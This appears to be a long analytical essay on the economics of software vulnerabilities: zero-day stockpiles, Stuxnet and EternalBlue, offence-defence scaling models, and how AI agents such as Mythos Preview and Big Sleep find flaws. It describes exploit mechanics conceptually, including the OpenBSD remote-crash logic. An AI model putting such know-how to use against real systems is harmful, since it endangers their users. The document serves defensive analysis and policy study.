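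Ablon and Bogart could calculate lifespans for 127 of the exploits. About half of these were still secret when the study ended, so their full lifespans were unknown. To account for them, Ablon and Bogart fitted a curve to the exploits that were no longer secret and extended it, as medical researchers do when patients outlive a trial. They estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average after its discovery, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted no more than 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor whether the source code was open reliably predicted how long an exploit would last.

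"Zero Days, Thousands of Nights" also estimates what share of a stockpile of vulnerabilities other people would find and publish in a given time. The median was 0.87% over 90 days and 5.76% over a year. Over the full 14 years of data, the share was about 40%.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got higher figures from public records. Of 2,679 serious vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, 12.7% had reports from at least two independent finders. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL. The OpenSSL figure represents only two flaws out of 57, and OpenSSL's records miss the best-known case, Heartbleed. Two separate teams found it within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for two years, but OpenSSL credited only one of them.

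RAND's estimate implies that other people would find about six flaws in a stockpile of 100 within a year, while the overall rate in *Taking Stock* implies 13. The gap is wider over short periods. Independent finders had reported 20.2% of the Android flaws a second time within three months, compared with RAND's figure of under 1%.

Much of the difference comes from whose discoveries each study counted. Herr and colleagues looked at people who report flaws to the maker, often for a reward. These people tend to search the same popular products with similar tools, and one of the finders counted was Google's fuzzing system. BUSBY chose flaws for their usefulness in attacks, mostly in Microsoft products, and found them with methods that public researchers may not have used. RAND counted a rediscovery only if someone outside found one of those flaws and made it public, so its data would miss a rival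 agency that found one and kept it secret.

Both studies probably miss some rediscoveries. Herr and colleagues could see duplicate reports only until the maker released a fix, since people have little reason to report a flaw after that. However, the first version of their paper also counted some automatic duplicates by mistake, and correcting this lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points. In that version, they also suggested that flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in attacks each year, a claim that still appears in an abstract of the paper. They dropped the calculation from the revision because no one outside government knows what its stock contains.

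RAND's two headline numbers also imply different rates of exposure. The lifespan estimate assumes that a secret flaw runs the same risk of exposure every year. If flaws last 6.9 years on average under that assumption, about 13.5% of them should become public each year, more than double RAND's other figure of 5.76%. The lower figure is a median across years that varied a great deal, and the stock of flaws behind it seems to include some whose fate was uncertain and some that programmers had accidentally removed while rewriting code. The lifespan calculation left out both groups. The two studies therefore probably disagree less than the usual comparison of 6% with 13% or more suggests, at least over a full year.

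An agency needs to know the chance that an enemy will find the particular flaw it is holding, and neither rate measures exactly that. Ablon and Bogart had no data from a rival group, so they used public discoveries as a stand-in and called the assumption weak. All these figures come from people searching by hand or with fuzzers, so they don't show how the overlap between finders changes when everyone has similar AI models.

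### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-known example of a state using zero-days. A security company in Belarus discovered the program in 2010. Stuxnet targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the program travelled on USB sticks.

Ablon and Bogart note that Stuxnet relied on four Windows zero-days. One was in the code that displays shortcut icons, so Stuxnet could start running as soon as somebody opened the USB stick's folder. Another, in the printing service, let it spread to other computers on the same network. The other two gave it full control of a machine. It then looked for Siemens software used to program industrial equipment. If the equipment matched the arrangement at Natanz, Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges and hid the altered instructions from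 the engineers. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around that time, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, which monitors nuclear programmes. Journalists have traced the operation to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

Stuxnet spread well beyond the plant. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010, most of them in Iran. Few of their owners suffered much damage, because the program was built not to interfere with other equipment.

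At least two of the four supposedly secret Windows flaws that Stuxnet used were already known to someone else. Symantec found that criminal malware had used the shortcut flaw in 2008 and that a magazine had described the printing flaw in 2009. Microsoft fixed neither until Stuxnet came to light, so other Windows users had been at risk in the meantime. Four flaws are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show why an agency can't assume that it alone knows about a flaw just because the maker hasn't fixed it.

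### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for the part of Windows that shares files between computers. Windows miscalculated how much memory part of an incoming message needed, and the resulting buffer overflow let an attacker run any code on the machine. The owner didn't have to click on anything, so one infected computer could attack the next by itself.

The NSA used the EternalBlue exploit for more than five years, according to *The Washington Post*, and some officials questioned whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret. In August 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools stolen from the agency. When the NSA realised that EternalBlue was among the stolen tools, it warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. The group published the exploit a month later.

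On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, someone released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread, encrypted the files on each computer and demanded payment to unlock them. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. England's health service cancelled around 19,000 appointments and put its costs at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage go as high as $4 billion. A researcher noticed that WannaCry checked for a web address before doing anything else, and stopped most of the outbreak by registering that address. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

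NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers, whom the same governments identified as the Russian military, hid it in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. It spread using EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA exploit. It also collected passwords from infected computers, which let it log in to machines that had Microsoft's fix, so one unpatched computer could put a whole company at risk. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million and the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

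It is hard to say how much of this was the NSA's fault. If it had reported the flaw five years earlier, most computers would probably have had the fix long before 2017. Flashpoint's *Evaluating the Vulnerabilities Equities Process and Policy* (2017) describes both outbreaks as putting pressure on the government to rethink how it balances secrecy and disclosure. But neither attack used a zero-day, since the fix was already available, and much of the damage happened because victims were slow to install it. NotPetya could also get around the fix with stolen passwords.

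An agency can also lose control of an exploit by using it. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group was using versions of NSA tools by March 2016, months before the first leak. Symantec thought the group had probably rebuilt them after seeing them used in an attack.

### What agencies can and can't tell us about AI

The history of secret stockpiles is evidence against the simplest catastrophic forecast, that software collapses once somebody holds enough unknown flaws. BUSBY alone had more than 200 exploits over 14 years, and the internet kept working. However, the size of government stockpiles is not publicly known. Healey estimated in 2016 that the US held dozens of zero-days, not thousands, and Joyce denied in 2017 that it had "massive stockpiles". The stockpiles may also have done harm without causing a collapse, because successful spying goes unnoticed.

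One reason for the calm was that few people had the skill to find exploitable vulnerabilities. Of the conditions that limited the damage, this is the one that automated discovery removes most directly. BUSBY's best year was 2010, when it found 29 vulnerabilities good enough to exploit. Using AI, Mozilla fixed more than 14 times as many Firefox bugs in April 2026. Many of those bugs would be no use to an attacker, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that a shortage of expert time caused much of the old scarcity. The Atlantic Council argues that the difficulty of finding flaws had also kept the spyware industry in check, and that AI is reducing that difficulty.

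AI may also increase the number of groups that hold exploits, depending on who can use the best models. If a few companies control access, the number able to build a large stockpile could stay small for a time, but it will grow once models that anyone can download are good enough. Exploits were already spreading beyond the small group of states and their suppliers. The Atlantic Council cites two kits of iPhone exploits, Coruna and DarkSword, that have reached organised criminals who couldn't have built them.

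Restraint is harder to judge. Agencies had a selfish reason to use zero-days sparingly, because each use gives the target a chance to notice and report the flaw. An agency that had paid $1 million for an exploit, or spent months developing one, would save it for targets that mattered. EternalBlue comes close to a natural experiment, because the same exploit passed from the NSA to others with different aims. The NSA had it for five years, and although it could spread by itself across the world, no known global outbreak came of it. Within eleven weeks of its publication there were two, even though the exploit was if anything weaker by then, because many computers had the fix.

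If exploits became easy to find, states would still have reasons to hold back from using them, such as fear of retaliation and the wish to keep an operation secret. But they would have less reason to save an exploit they could replace the next day. Criminals who want ransoms from as many victims as possible have never had much reason to hold back, apart from the price of exploits.

Precise sabotage requires detailed knowledge of the target as well as software flaws. The people who built Stuxnet needed to know which equipment Natanz used, how it was arranged and what would damage it without attracting attention. A model that finds vulnerabilities in Windows doesn't provide that knowledge, so this kind of sabotage should stay difficult for longer than ordinary break-ins. The people behind WannaCry didn't need it because they were willing to hit anyone who hadn't updated Windows.

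## Does finding flaws use them up, and who gains?

When an agency reports a flaw, it gives up an exploit. How much safer this makes everyone else depends on how many other flaws attackers could use. *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2014) compares two cases. If a program has ten serious flaws, fixing one removes a tenth of them. If it has 10,000, fixing one makes almost no difference, and two countries that find 50 each will probably have none in common.

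Schneier wanted the US government to fix almost all the flaws it found. He thought flaws were plentiful, which seems to favour keeping them secret. But he also thought some were much easier to find than others, so when one person finds a flaw, someone else has often just found it or soon will.

Dan Geer, another security specialist, made a bolder proposal that August in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a speech to the Black Hat security conference (Geer, 2014). He wanted the government to buy up the world's supply of software flaws. According to Threatpost's *Dan Geer security at the forefront of policy decisions*, the government would pay ten times any competing bid and then publish everything it bought, making everyone's stockpile worthless. This could work only if the supply is limited. At $1 million each, 200 flaws would cost $200 million, which a rich state can afford, but 200,000 would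 cost $200 billion.

### Two attempts to measure the supply

If finding flaws uses them up, people should find fewer in any one version of a program as it ages. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for this decline in ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. He first counted the flaws discovered in each quarter after release for one version each of four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0), which had between 39 and 111 recorded flaws apiece. He tried to fit a falling line and an exponential curve to the counts, but neither showed a decline he could distinguish from chance.

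He then sorted 1,391 flaws by the year in which the first affected software came out. Of the groups for 1997 to 2000, only 1999 showed a clear fall. Severe flaws didn't run out any faster than minor ones. When he pooled all the years, discoveries did fall with age, but partly for a spurious reason, since software released in 2000 could not have had a six-year-old flaw by 2003. Even that flattering curve implies that half the flaws would still be undiscovered after about 2.8 years. (Rescorla's own text gives 2.5 years in one passage and 3.5 in another.)

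These results don't rule out a decline in the supply of flaws. With only 39 flaws in FreeBSD, random variation could easily have masked a real decline. Rescorla claimed only that years of effort by many talented people should have produced a visible benefit but hadn't.

Rescorla also questioned disclosure itself, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. Disclosure reduces the total damage only if p × (S + P) is greater than P, where p is the chance that attackers would otherwise have found the flaw themselves, S is the damage they would do while it was still secret, and P is the damage they do once it is public. If S is $1 million and P is $4 million, p has to be above 80%. He thought p was usually far lower.

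The answer changes if users install fixes quickly. If automatic updates cut P to $100,000, disclosure pays off whenever p is above about 9%. Rescorla recommended faster patching for this reason. He also exempted research on automatic discovery from his criticism, so his paper is not an argument against searching with AI.

The paper annoyed many people who looked for flaws. Whelan (2004), replying on a security mailing list, compared Rescorla to a man in a sinking ship who stops bailing because the water level isn't going down. The comparison suits a product that keeps gaining new code, but Rescorla had counted only flaws that were present when each version came out. Thor Lancelot Simon objected, more convincingly, that Rescorla had assumed researchers find flaws in random order, whereas in Simon's experience different people tend to find the same ones. Rescorla replied that this question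 was open and needed more study. Another reader, whom Rescorla also quoted, objected that he had underestimated the damage from secret flaws by ignoring large-scale automated attacks.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) found the decline that Rescorla had missed. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long made security a priority, so if it showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, then read old versions of the code to work out when each one had first appeared. Eighty-seven were already in the version the study started with.

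Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. By the estimates of a statistical model fitted to the gaps between reports, the rate fell from one every 20 days to one every 42, and people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 40. The decline was slow, and it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws.

Ozment and Schechter blamed Rescorla's result partly on his data, because ICAT often left out older versions that had the same flaw. But Rescorla had noticed this too, and argued that it would make flaws seem to run out faster than they did, so it may not explain the disagreement. OpenBSD's unusual care and the longer record may matter more.

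A fall in reports can also mean that fewer people are looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that they had no measure of effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people writing security fixes for Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This makes it hard to tell whether a decline means that fewer flaws remain or that fewer people are looking for them.

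In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020, added nine years of Firefox, and concluded that both had become less vulnerable with age. But AI later found hundreds of security bugs in Firefox and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that was present for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied. As with the fuzzing plateau, a declining rate of discovery is a poor guide to what a new method would find, and Lbath and colleagues still call depletion an open question.

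### What the attacker keeps

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) focus on the share of flaws that each side finds, rather than on whether flaws are sparse or plentiful. They treat everyone who wants the flaws fixed as a single defender, and an attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has not found.

Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds a fraction a of them, and the defender finds and fixes a fraction d. If the two searches are independent, the defender fixes a fraction d of the flaws the attacker found, which leaves the attacker with a(1 − d)N.

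Suppose an attacker and a defender search equally well for the 1,000 flaws in a system, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If each finds 5%, the attacker finds 50 flaws and the defender fixes an average of 2.5 of those, leaving 47.5. On average, the attacker is left with 250 if each finds half, 90 if each finds 90%, and 9.9 if each finds 99%. Better searching on both sides therefore helps the attacker until each finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

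Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling and find it in land wars too. A country that walls off half its border gains little, because invaders go around the wall. Doubling the wall's length to cover the whole border more than doubles its value.

An attacker may need only one flaw that still works. By the same formula, finding one takes two discoveries on average when the defender has fixed half the flaws, ten when the defender has fixed 90%, and a hundred at 99%. Defence gets easier relative to attack as more flaws are fixed, but it still takes a lot of work. If each discovery takes the same effort, a defender who has fixed 500 of 1,000 flaws has done 250 times as much work as an attacker who needs to find only two. At 99%, the defender has made 990 discoveries to the attacker's 100, which is still about ten times as much work.

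Human researchers seem to have worked near the low end of this scale. RAND's estimate that outsiders find about 6% of a stockpile in a year is close to the 5% case, in which an attacker can expect to keep nearly everything. So if AI improves both searches equally, it should at first make security worse.

Garfinkel and Dafoe simplify their calculation by assuming that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that programmers add no new flaws, and that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws until none are left. They report that relaxing these assumptions within reason doesn't remove the rise and fall. With diminishing returns like those in fuzzing, finding the last few per cent of flaws would still take a great deal of effort.

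### Machines that nobody has updated

The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, which isn't true for the many users whose machines don't get the fix. Suppose 30% of machines never get fixes. In the 90% case, the attacker has found 900 flaws. The defender has missed 90 of them, and these work everywhere. The other 810 still work on 30% of machines, which makes them equivalent to 243 flaws that work everywhere. The attacker's total is then equivalent to 333 flaws instead of 90.

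That is still too low, because attackers can also learn about flaws they hadn't found by studying the fixes. If they study every fix, they can use all 900 flaws the defender found against machines that haven't been updated, and the total rises to 360.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Every machine updated | 30% not updated | 30% not updated, and attackers study the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 | 48 | 62.5 |
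| 50% | 250 | 325 | 400 |
| 90% | 90 | 333 | 360 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 304 | 307 |

When updates are slow, the danger still rises quickly but hardly falls again. For a device that never gets updates, it doesn't fall at all. If each side finds 90% of the 1,000 flaws and publishes or uses them, together they know roughly 990, all of which still work against the device. Its owner would have been safer if nobody had looked for flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the question of balance to organisations that are slow to adopt new defences.

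A 30% share of machines without the fix is plausible for at least the first several months. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson's paper modelling the race between fixes and exploits, assumes from earlier measurements that half of machines have a typical fix after 100 days. On its curve, 30% would still lack the fix after about 173 days.

Lohn and Jackson also estimated that if machines could write both patches and exploits instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed at the hundred-day mark than in 2022. Attackers can use a new exploit at once, but administrators test a patch first because a bad one can do as much harm as an attack. Installing patches five times faster would cut the peak number of exposed systems by about 25%, roughly twice the reduction from writing patches instantly.

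### When both sides use the same model

So far we have assumed that the two searches are independent, as they might be if two people with different training read the same program. Two copies of the same AI model are more likely to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated tools to increase this overlap, and calculated that it would favour the defender.

Suppose each side finds 500 of the 1,000 flaws, but the defender has also found 80% of the attacker's. The attacker is left with 100, instead of the 250 expected if the two searches were independent. If the two lists are identical, the attacker is left with none. In principle, then, a defender who uses the same model as the attackers only needs to find the flaws that this model can find.

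But the defender has to search first. If criminals run the model on a new release in the evening and its maker runs it a month later, the criminals can use all 500 flaws for that month and until the maker fixes them. This is why early access for defenders, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations with Mythos Preview, should help. If the defender has found and fixed 90% of the flaws when attackers can find only half, the attackers are left with 50 they can use. If the attackers have the better model and the percentages are reversed, they are left with 450.

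Attackers can also try to avoid the overlap. Chauvin (2026) notes in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that they already do this with fuzzing. OSS-Fuzz reports which parts of a program its fuzzers reach, so attackers look at the rest. They could do the same with AI by searching neglected software, using a different model or giving the same model better tools. Chauvin still thinks two sides reviewing the same code with the same model would probably find many of the same flaws. The data Garfinkel and Dafoe wanted, on how often automated tools find the same flaws, would still settle the point.

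### Faster search and more inventive search

Lohn and Jackson distinguish two kinds of progress in discovery, which benefit different parties. They describe the rate of discovery with the formula R = C × t^(−α), where t is the time spent searching. C sets how quickly flaws turn up at the start, and α sets how fast the rate then drops. A searcher with only a few tricks has a high α, because those tricks soon stop working.

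The total approaches a limit when α is above 1, however long the search lasts, but keeps growing when α is below 1. In experiments, simple fuzzers had an α between 2 and 4. People competing for rewards in bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, had an α of about 0.4 as a group.

In Lohn and Jackson's examples, which use numbers they chose and count from the end of the first week, the fuzzer would find about 43 flaws in all, nearly all of them within ten weeks. The bounty hunters would find about 97 in the first year and 416 in ten years. Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that a real program can't have an endless supply of flaws, but the people in their data showed no sign of running out of flaws to find.

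If AI is a faster fuzzer, a software maker can run it before release, find nearly every flaw it can detect, and leave attackers little to find. If AI is more like a crowd of bounty hunters, it will keep finding flaws long after release, and each one will need a fix that some users won't install. Lohn and Jackson concluded that funders should prefer speed to creativity. That advice is hard to follow now because language models have improved at both, and no single group decides what they will be good at.

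The argument also treats an undiscovered flaw as safe. That is reasonable if only defenders would have the inventive tool. If attackers will have it anyway, a defender who refuses to use it saves some work but leaves all the flaws for attackers to find.

### From a sparse search to a dense one

Timothée Chauvin, who had reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview with the research group Epoch AI, argues that AI is moving the search past the dangerous middle of the curve. In his account, skilled labour was so scarce that attackers and defenders each examined a small part of the world's code and rarely examined the same code, a condition he calls sparse sampling. Fuzzing made little difference because writing harnesses took so much work. AI needs far less preparation, which makes dense sampling possible for the first time, and if defenders find every vulnerability, attackers have no zero-days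 left.

Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools such as fuzzers, found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. His main reason is that nobody had searched most of that code for vulnerabilities before, so the model found the easy ones. He also thinks that severe flaws are usually easy to spot for someone reading the right lines, even when they are hard to exploit.

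If he is right, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code as Mythos Preview did. People can check this prediction. If 70% of the severe flaws have already been found, a later model could add at most 43 for every 100 known ones, or at most 25 if 80% have been found.

Even after defenders find three-quarters of a system's flaws, attackers could still have many to use. If defenders fix all the flaws they find and attackers soon get equally good models, independent searches of a system with 1,000 flaws would leave attackers with about 188 zero-days. If 30% of machines go without updates, the total is equivalent to 356 zero-days, just below the peak of 357 in that version of the model. Chauvin's estimate would therefore put the reviewed code past the peak for people who update promptly, and almost exactly at it for everyone taken together.

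Chauvin reaches much the same view without the arithmetic. He expects defence to win in the long run but 2026 and 2027 to be rough, because each fix exposes the users who don't install it. He also points out that attackers have never used most of the vulnerabilities available to them. In 2025, software makers and researchers disclosed about 4,000 vulnerabilities rated critical, while CISA added about 240 to its list of flaws that attackers were known to be using. He attributes the difference mostly to attackers' shortage of time, which AI will also ease. Even if no zero-days were left, AI agents could still break into networks in other ways, such as by tricking employees with well-written messages.

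### Subtler flaws and new code

Any estimate like Chauvin's depends on the total number of flaws, which is uncertain because nobody can count those that no method has yet found. If the search found 750 severe flaws, that is 75% of the total if the reviewed code had 1,000, but only 25% if it had 3,000. In the second case, better models would make security worse before they made it better. The 67.6% that Ozment and Schechter calculated for OpenBSD had the same problem, because they projected it from what people were finding with the methods of the time.

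Chauvin thinks it reasonable to expect each generation of models to find more elaborate flaws. He names three kinds that reading alone may miss: the use of memory after a program has released it, errors that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, and, though he is least sure of this one, weaknesses in the design of cryptographic protocols. Flaws that depend on several distant parts of a program could plausibly be another kind. But attackers need to find these flaws too, and if that takes the best models, fewer people will be able to do it, at least until cheaper models catch up.

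Programmers also keep adding flaws. Of the 140 in the OpenBSD study, 53 were in code written after the study began, and Shi and colleagues found that recent developers don't necessarily write safer code than earlier ones. AI may add to the problem. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a forecast that AI will produce "a larger number of more complex products to defend".

When new code keeps adding flaws, the supply settles at some level instead of running out, but searching is still worthwhile because finding a larger share lowers that level. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws to a program every year, and defenders find and fix a constant share of the flaws present. If they find 5% a year, the number left at the end of each year eventually settles at 1,900. If they find half, it settles at 100, and if they find 90%, at about 11. Garfinkel and Dafoe similarly say that defence gains a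 lasting advantage only if defenders find a large majority of the flaws, and find them faster than programmers add new ones.

The timing of a search matters as much as its thoroughness. A flaw that the maker finds before release needs no public announcement or update, so it never endangers users who are slow to install updates. The maker of a closed product also has sole access to the unreleased code. A brief from Harvard's Belfer Center attributes this advantage to any organisation that can check for common errors before it ships. Chauvin expects AI searches to move to this stage, after which new code would ship with few flaws. Software already in use is harder to protect, because every flaw that defenders find has to be disclosed and repaired, and the update installed, while attackers watch.

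## How does a language model find a vulnerability?

The share of a program's flaws that an AI finds depends partly on how it searches. A fuzzer tests a program without using any information about what the program is for, while an agent works more like a human reviewer. The agent reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what might go wrong, and runs the program to test that hypothesis.

### From source code to report

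Carlini and colleagues describe using Mythos Preview with a simple scaffold, the software around a model. The scaffold puts the program and its source code in a sealed-off environment with no internet connection. The model rates each source file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet might get a 5. Agents then start on the highest-rated files.

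Each agent gets a short request to find a vulnerability and no further help. With the toy message program, it might read the copying code and notice that nothing compares the message's length with 20. It would then check whether a stranger's message can reach that code, since an earlier function might already reject long messages. If no earlier function does, the agent builds the program with a memory checker and sends it an overlong message. An error from the checker confirms the agent's hypothesis. If there is no error, the agent can print values while the program runs, or pause it in a debugger, and revise the hypothesis. Finally, it either reports that it found nothing or writes up the flaw and includes an input that triggers it.

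Another run of the model then reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and worth anyone's time. This removes flaws that are technically valid but would affect one user in a million, but it also removes some good findings. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had 24 combinations of model and scaffold (the agent software, or "harness") recheck their own reports. They kept 3,979 real findings and discarded another 455, about a tenth of all the real findings, counting a flaw once for each combination that found it.

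The memory checker is more dependable. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 112 Firefox bugs with a checker's help. Anthropic reported them to Mozilla, and all 112 were real.

### The OpenBSD flaw

Mythos Preview's discovery of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, since fixed by the developers, shows the kind of reasoning involved. When one computer sends data to another over the internet, it numbers every byte. The receiver reports which ranges have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps so that it can resend only what is missing. OpenBSD added support for these reports in 1998. When a report arrives, OpenBSD's code deletes any gap that has been filled and, if there is a new gap further on, adds it to the end of the list.

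Carlini and colleagues explain that this code contained two mistakes. First, it checked the end of a reported range but not the start. This is normally harmless, because a report that bytes −5 to 10 have arrived has the same effect as a report of bytes 1 to 10. The second mistake mattered only if a single report deleted the last remaining gap and also added a new one. The code would then try to attach the new gap to the deleted one, write to an invalid address and crash the machine.

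That combination requires the reported range to start both before the gap and after the last byte received. This is possible because the byte numbers return to zero after reaching a maximum, like the hours on a clock. Suppose the gap begins at one o'clock and the last data received was at three. Eight o'clock is five hours before one and five hours after three. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by taking the shorter way round the clock, so it would treat a start at eight as both before the gap and after the last data received. Since the code never checked the start of the range, a stranger could crash the machine remotely by sending such a number.

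To find this bug by reading the code, an agent has to work out what would make the crash possible and then check whether anything in the code rules it out. A coverage-guided fuzzer would get little guidance from coverage, because only a narrow range of starting numbers causes the crash, and trying a number just outside that range runs no more new code than trying one far from it.

### What reading adds

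The reversed comparison that Bajaj and colleagues found in Apple's operating systems contradicted a comment above it. According to the comment, the code should reuse a block of memory if it was large enough, but the code reused it when it was too small. The comment made the mistake easy to recognise, but fuzzers don't use comments.

An agent can also write its own harness. To test another suspected flaw in Apple's system, which had been there for over a decade, the agent had to take part in a complicated network exchange and break the protocol's rules at the right moment. Existing software for that protocol wasn't flexible enough, so the agent wrote its own version of one side of the exchange.

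The biggest difference is that agents can look for errors that never cause a crash, such as a web shop showing one customer another customer's invoice. Bajaj and colleagues found agents well suited to finding such flaws, because an agent can work out an application's rules and test whether the application obeys them.

### Why the task suits a model

*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* argues that few problems could suit a language model better than finding vulnerabilities. Specialists have thoroughly documented the known classes of flaw, and models have learned from those documents and from vast amounts of source code. Much of the work is recognising a known kind of flaw in unfamiliar code and working out whether an attacker can reach it. The result is easy to check because an exploit either works or doesn't.

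Running a model repeatedly is worthwhile because its results are easy to check. Suppose a single run has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw. Fifty independent runs would have a 92% chance of finding it, and with the memory checker, people wouldn't have to read the failed runs. In practice, runs of the same model find different flaws. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests, an average run found between 68% and 91% of the flaws that the same model found across two runs.

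The Ptaceks say the smartest researcher they know agreed that agents would find working zero-days almost everywhere, but saw these as variations on published work. Many techniques have never been written down, so models may not have learned them. That would leave some work for the very best people, though the Ptaceks add that the findings with the most impact in their own careers were mostly boring.

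### Carlini's loop

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used a method that takes about 15 minutes to program. A short script runs an agent on every source file in a project, each time asking it to look for an exploitable flaw starting from that file. The script then gives each report to a new agent, which checks whether the flaw is exploitable. According to the Ptaceks, almost every report that passed this check was correct. Carlini's team found 500 confirmed high-severity flaws using Opus 4.6.

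Much of the method's success comes from starting agents in different files, because each agent then takes a different route through the code. The method also works for flaws other than memory errors. In Ghost, a program for publishing websites, it revealed a way to inject commands into the database.

### More structured designs

In 2024, Google Project Zero and Google DeepMind gave their agent, Big Sleep, a narrower task. They showed it recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database program, and asked it to look for related problems the developers had not fixed. Google Project Zero (2024) explains that attackers often find variants of old flaws, and that a known flaw gives a model a concrete theory to start from.

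In the successful run, the agent flagged the way SQLite handled certain search conditions as a possible bug and adapted a test that came with the code change. The test failed because a component was missing, so the agent searched the code for a substitute and wrote a new query. The query crashed SQLite, though for a slightly different reason than the agent had proposed. SQLite used −1 as a special column number, but one function treated it as an ordinary number and wrote outside its memory. The agent explained the problem clearly only after the crash.

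SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release. The Big Sleep team ran the fuzzer AFL on SQLite for 150 CPU-hours without finding the flaw. The team still thought a fuzzer built for the target would be at least as effective as its agent, which then ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google's *A summer of security* reports that Big Sleep later used a lead from the company's threat analysts to find a critical SQLite flaw that only attackers had known about.

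The finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge of August 2025 mostly combined models with fuzzers. Seven teams, chosen from 42, built systems that ran for about 143 hours without human help on real C and Java software. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in it, most of them newly made so that models couldn't remember the answers from training. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of these and patched 43, and also found the 18 real zero-days. They found 86% of the planted flaws in the final, up from 37% in the semifinal a year before.

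DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts each successful proof, patch, verdict on an existing report and bundle of linked findings as one task, so the average covers more than finding flaws. The presentation puts total spending on computing and models at $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 flaws. Because seven teams searched the same code and also wrote patches, the cost of finding one flaw probably lies between the two figures. Neither includes the cost of the engineers who spent up to two years building the systems.

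*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the seven systems worked. Five of them paired fuzzing with a search led by a model. When the model wrote an input that almost triggered a flaw, the system passed it to the fuzzer to mutate. In three of the systems, the fuzzer also reported which code it had reached, which helped the model choose what to try next. Some teams used one agent to steer the program to the suspicious line and another to try to trigger the flaw there.

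The final scores are weak evidence of which design was best. Team Atlanta, which ran many independent methods side by side, scored 392.8 points. Trail of Bits came second with 219.4, using cheaper models only where ordinary tools fell short. Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the gap to system failures. One challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the leading systems.

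TitanCA, a project of Singapore Management University and the Singapore government's technology agency, examines new code one function at a time as programmers submit it (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *TitanCA*, 2026). It first compares each function with a library of known vulnerable ones. A trained model then reasons about the functions that don't match and drops those it considers safe. Four agents assess the rest. One argues that the code is vulnerable, another defends it, a third summarises the argument and a fourth decides. To adapt the system to a particular organisation, the developers also retrain the models on the false alarms they produced there.

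By March 2026, TitanCA had found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software, 118 of which had CVE records. It had examined code from more than 127,000 projects, so it found about one flaw for every 626 projects. This rate seems to reflect a design that favours precision. The developers had first trained a single model to do the whole job, but it produced too many false alarms to handle.

### Is a strong model enough?

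The Ptaceks had imagined security agents equipped with many special analysis tools, but Carlini got his results without such tools. They see this as part of a pattern that the AI researcher Richard Sutton described in 2019, in which general methods with more data and computing power repeatedly outperform methods built on human expertise. A friend of theirs at a large software company disagreed and expects people who can supply good analysis tools to stay ahead.

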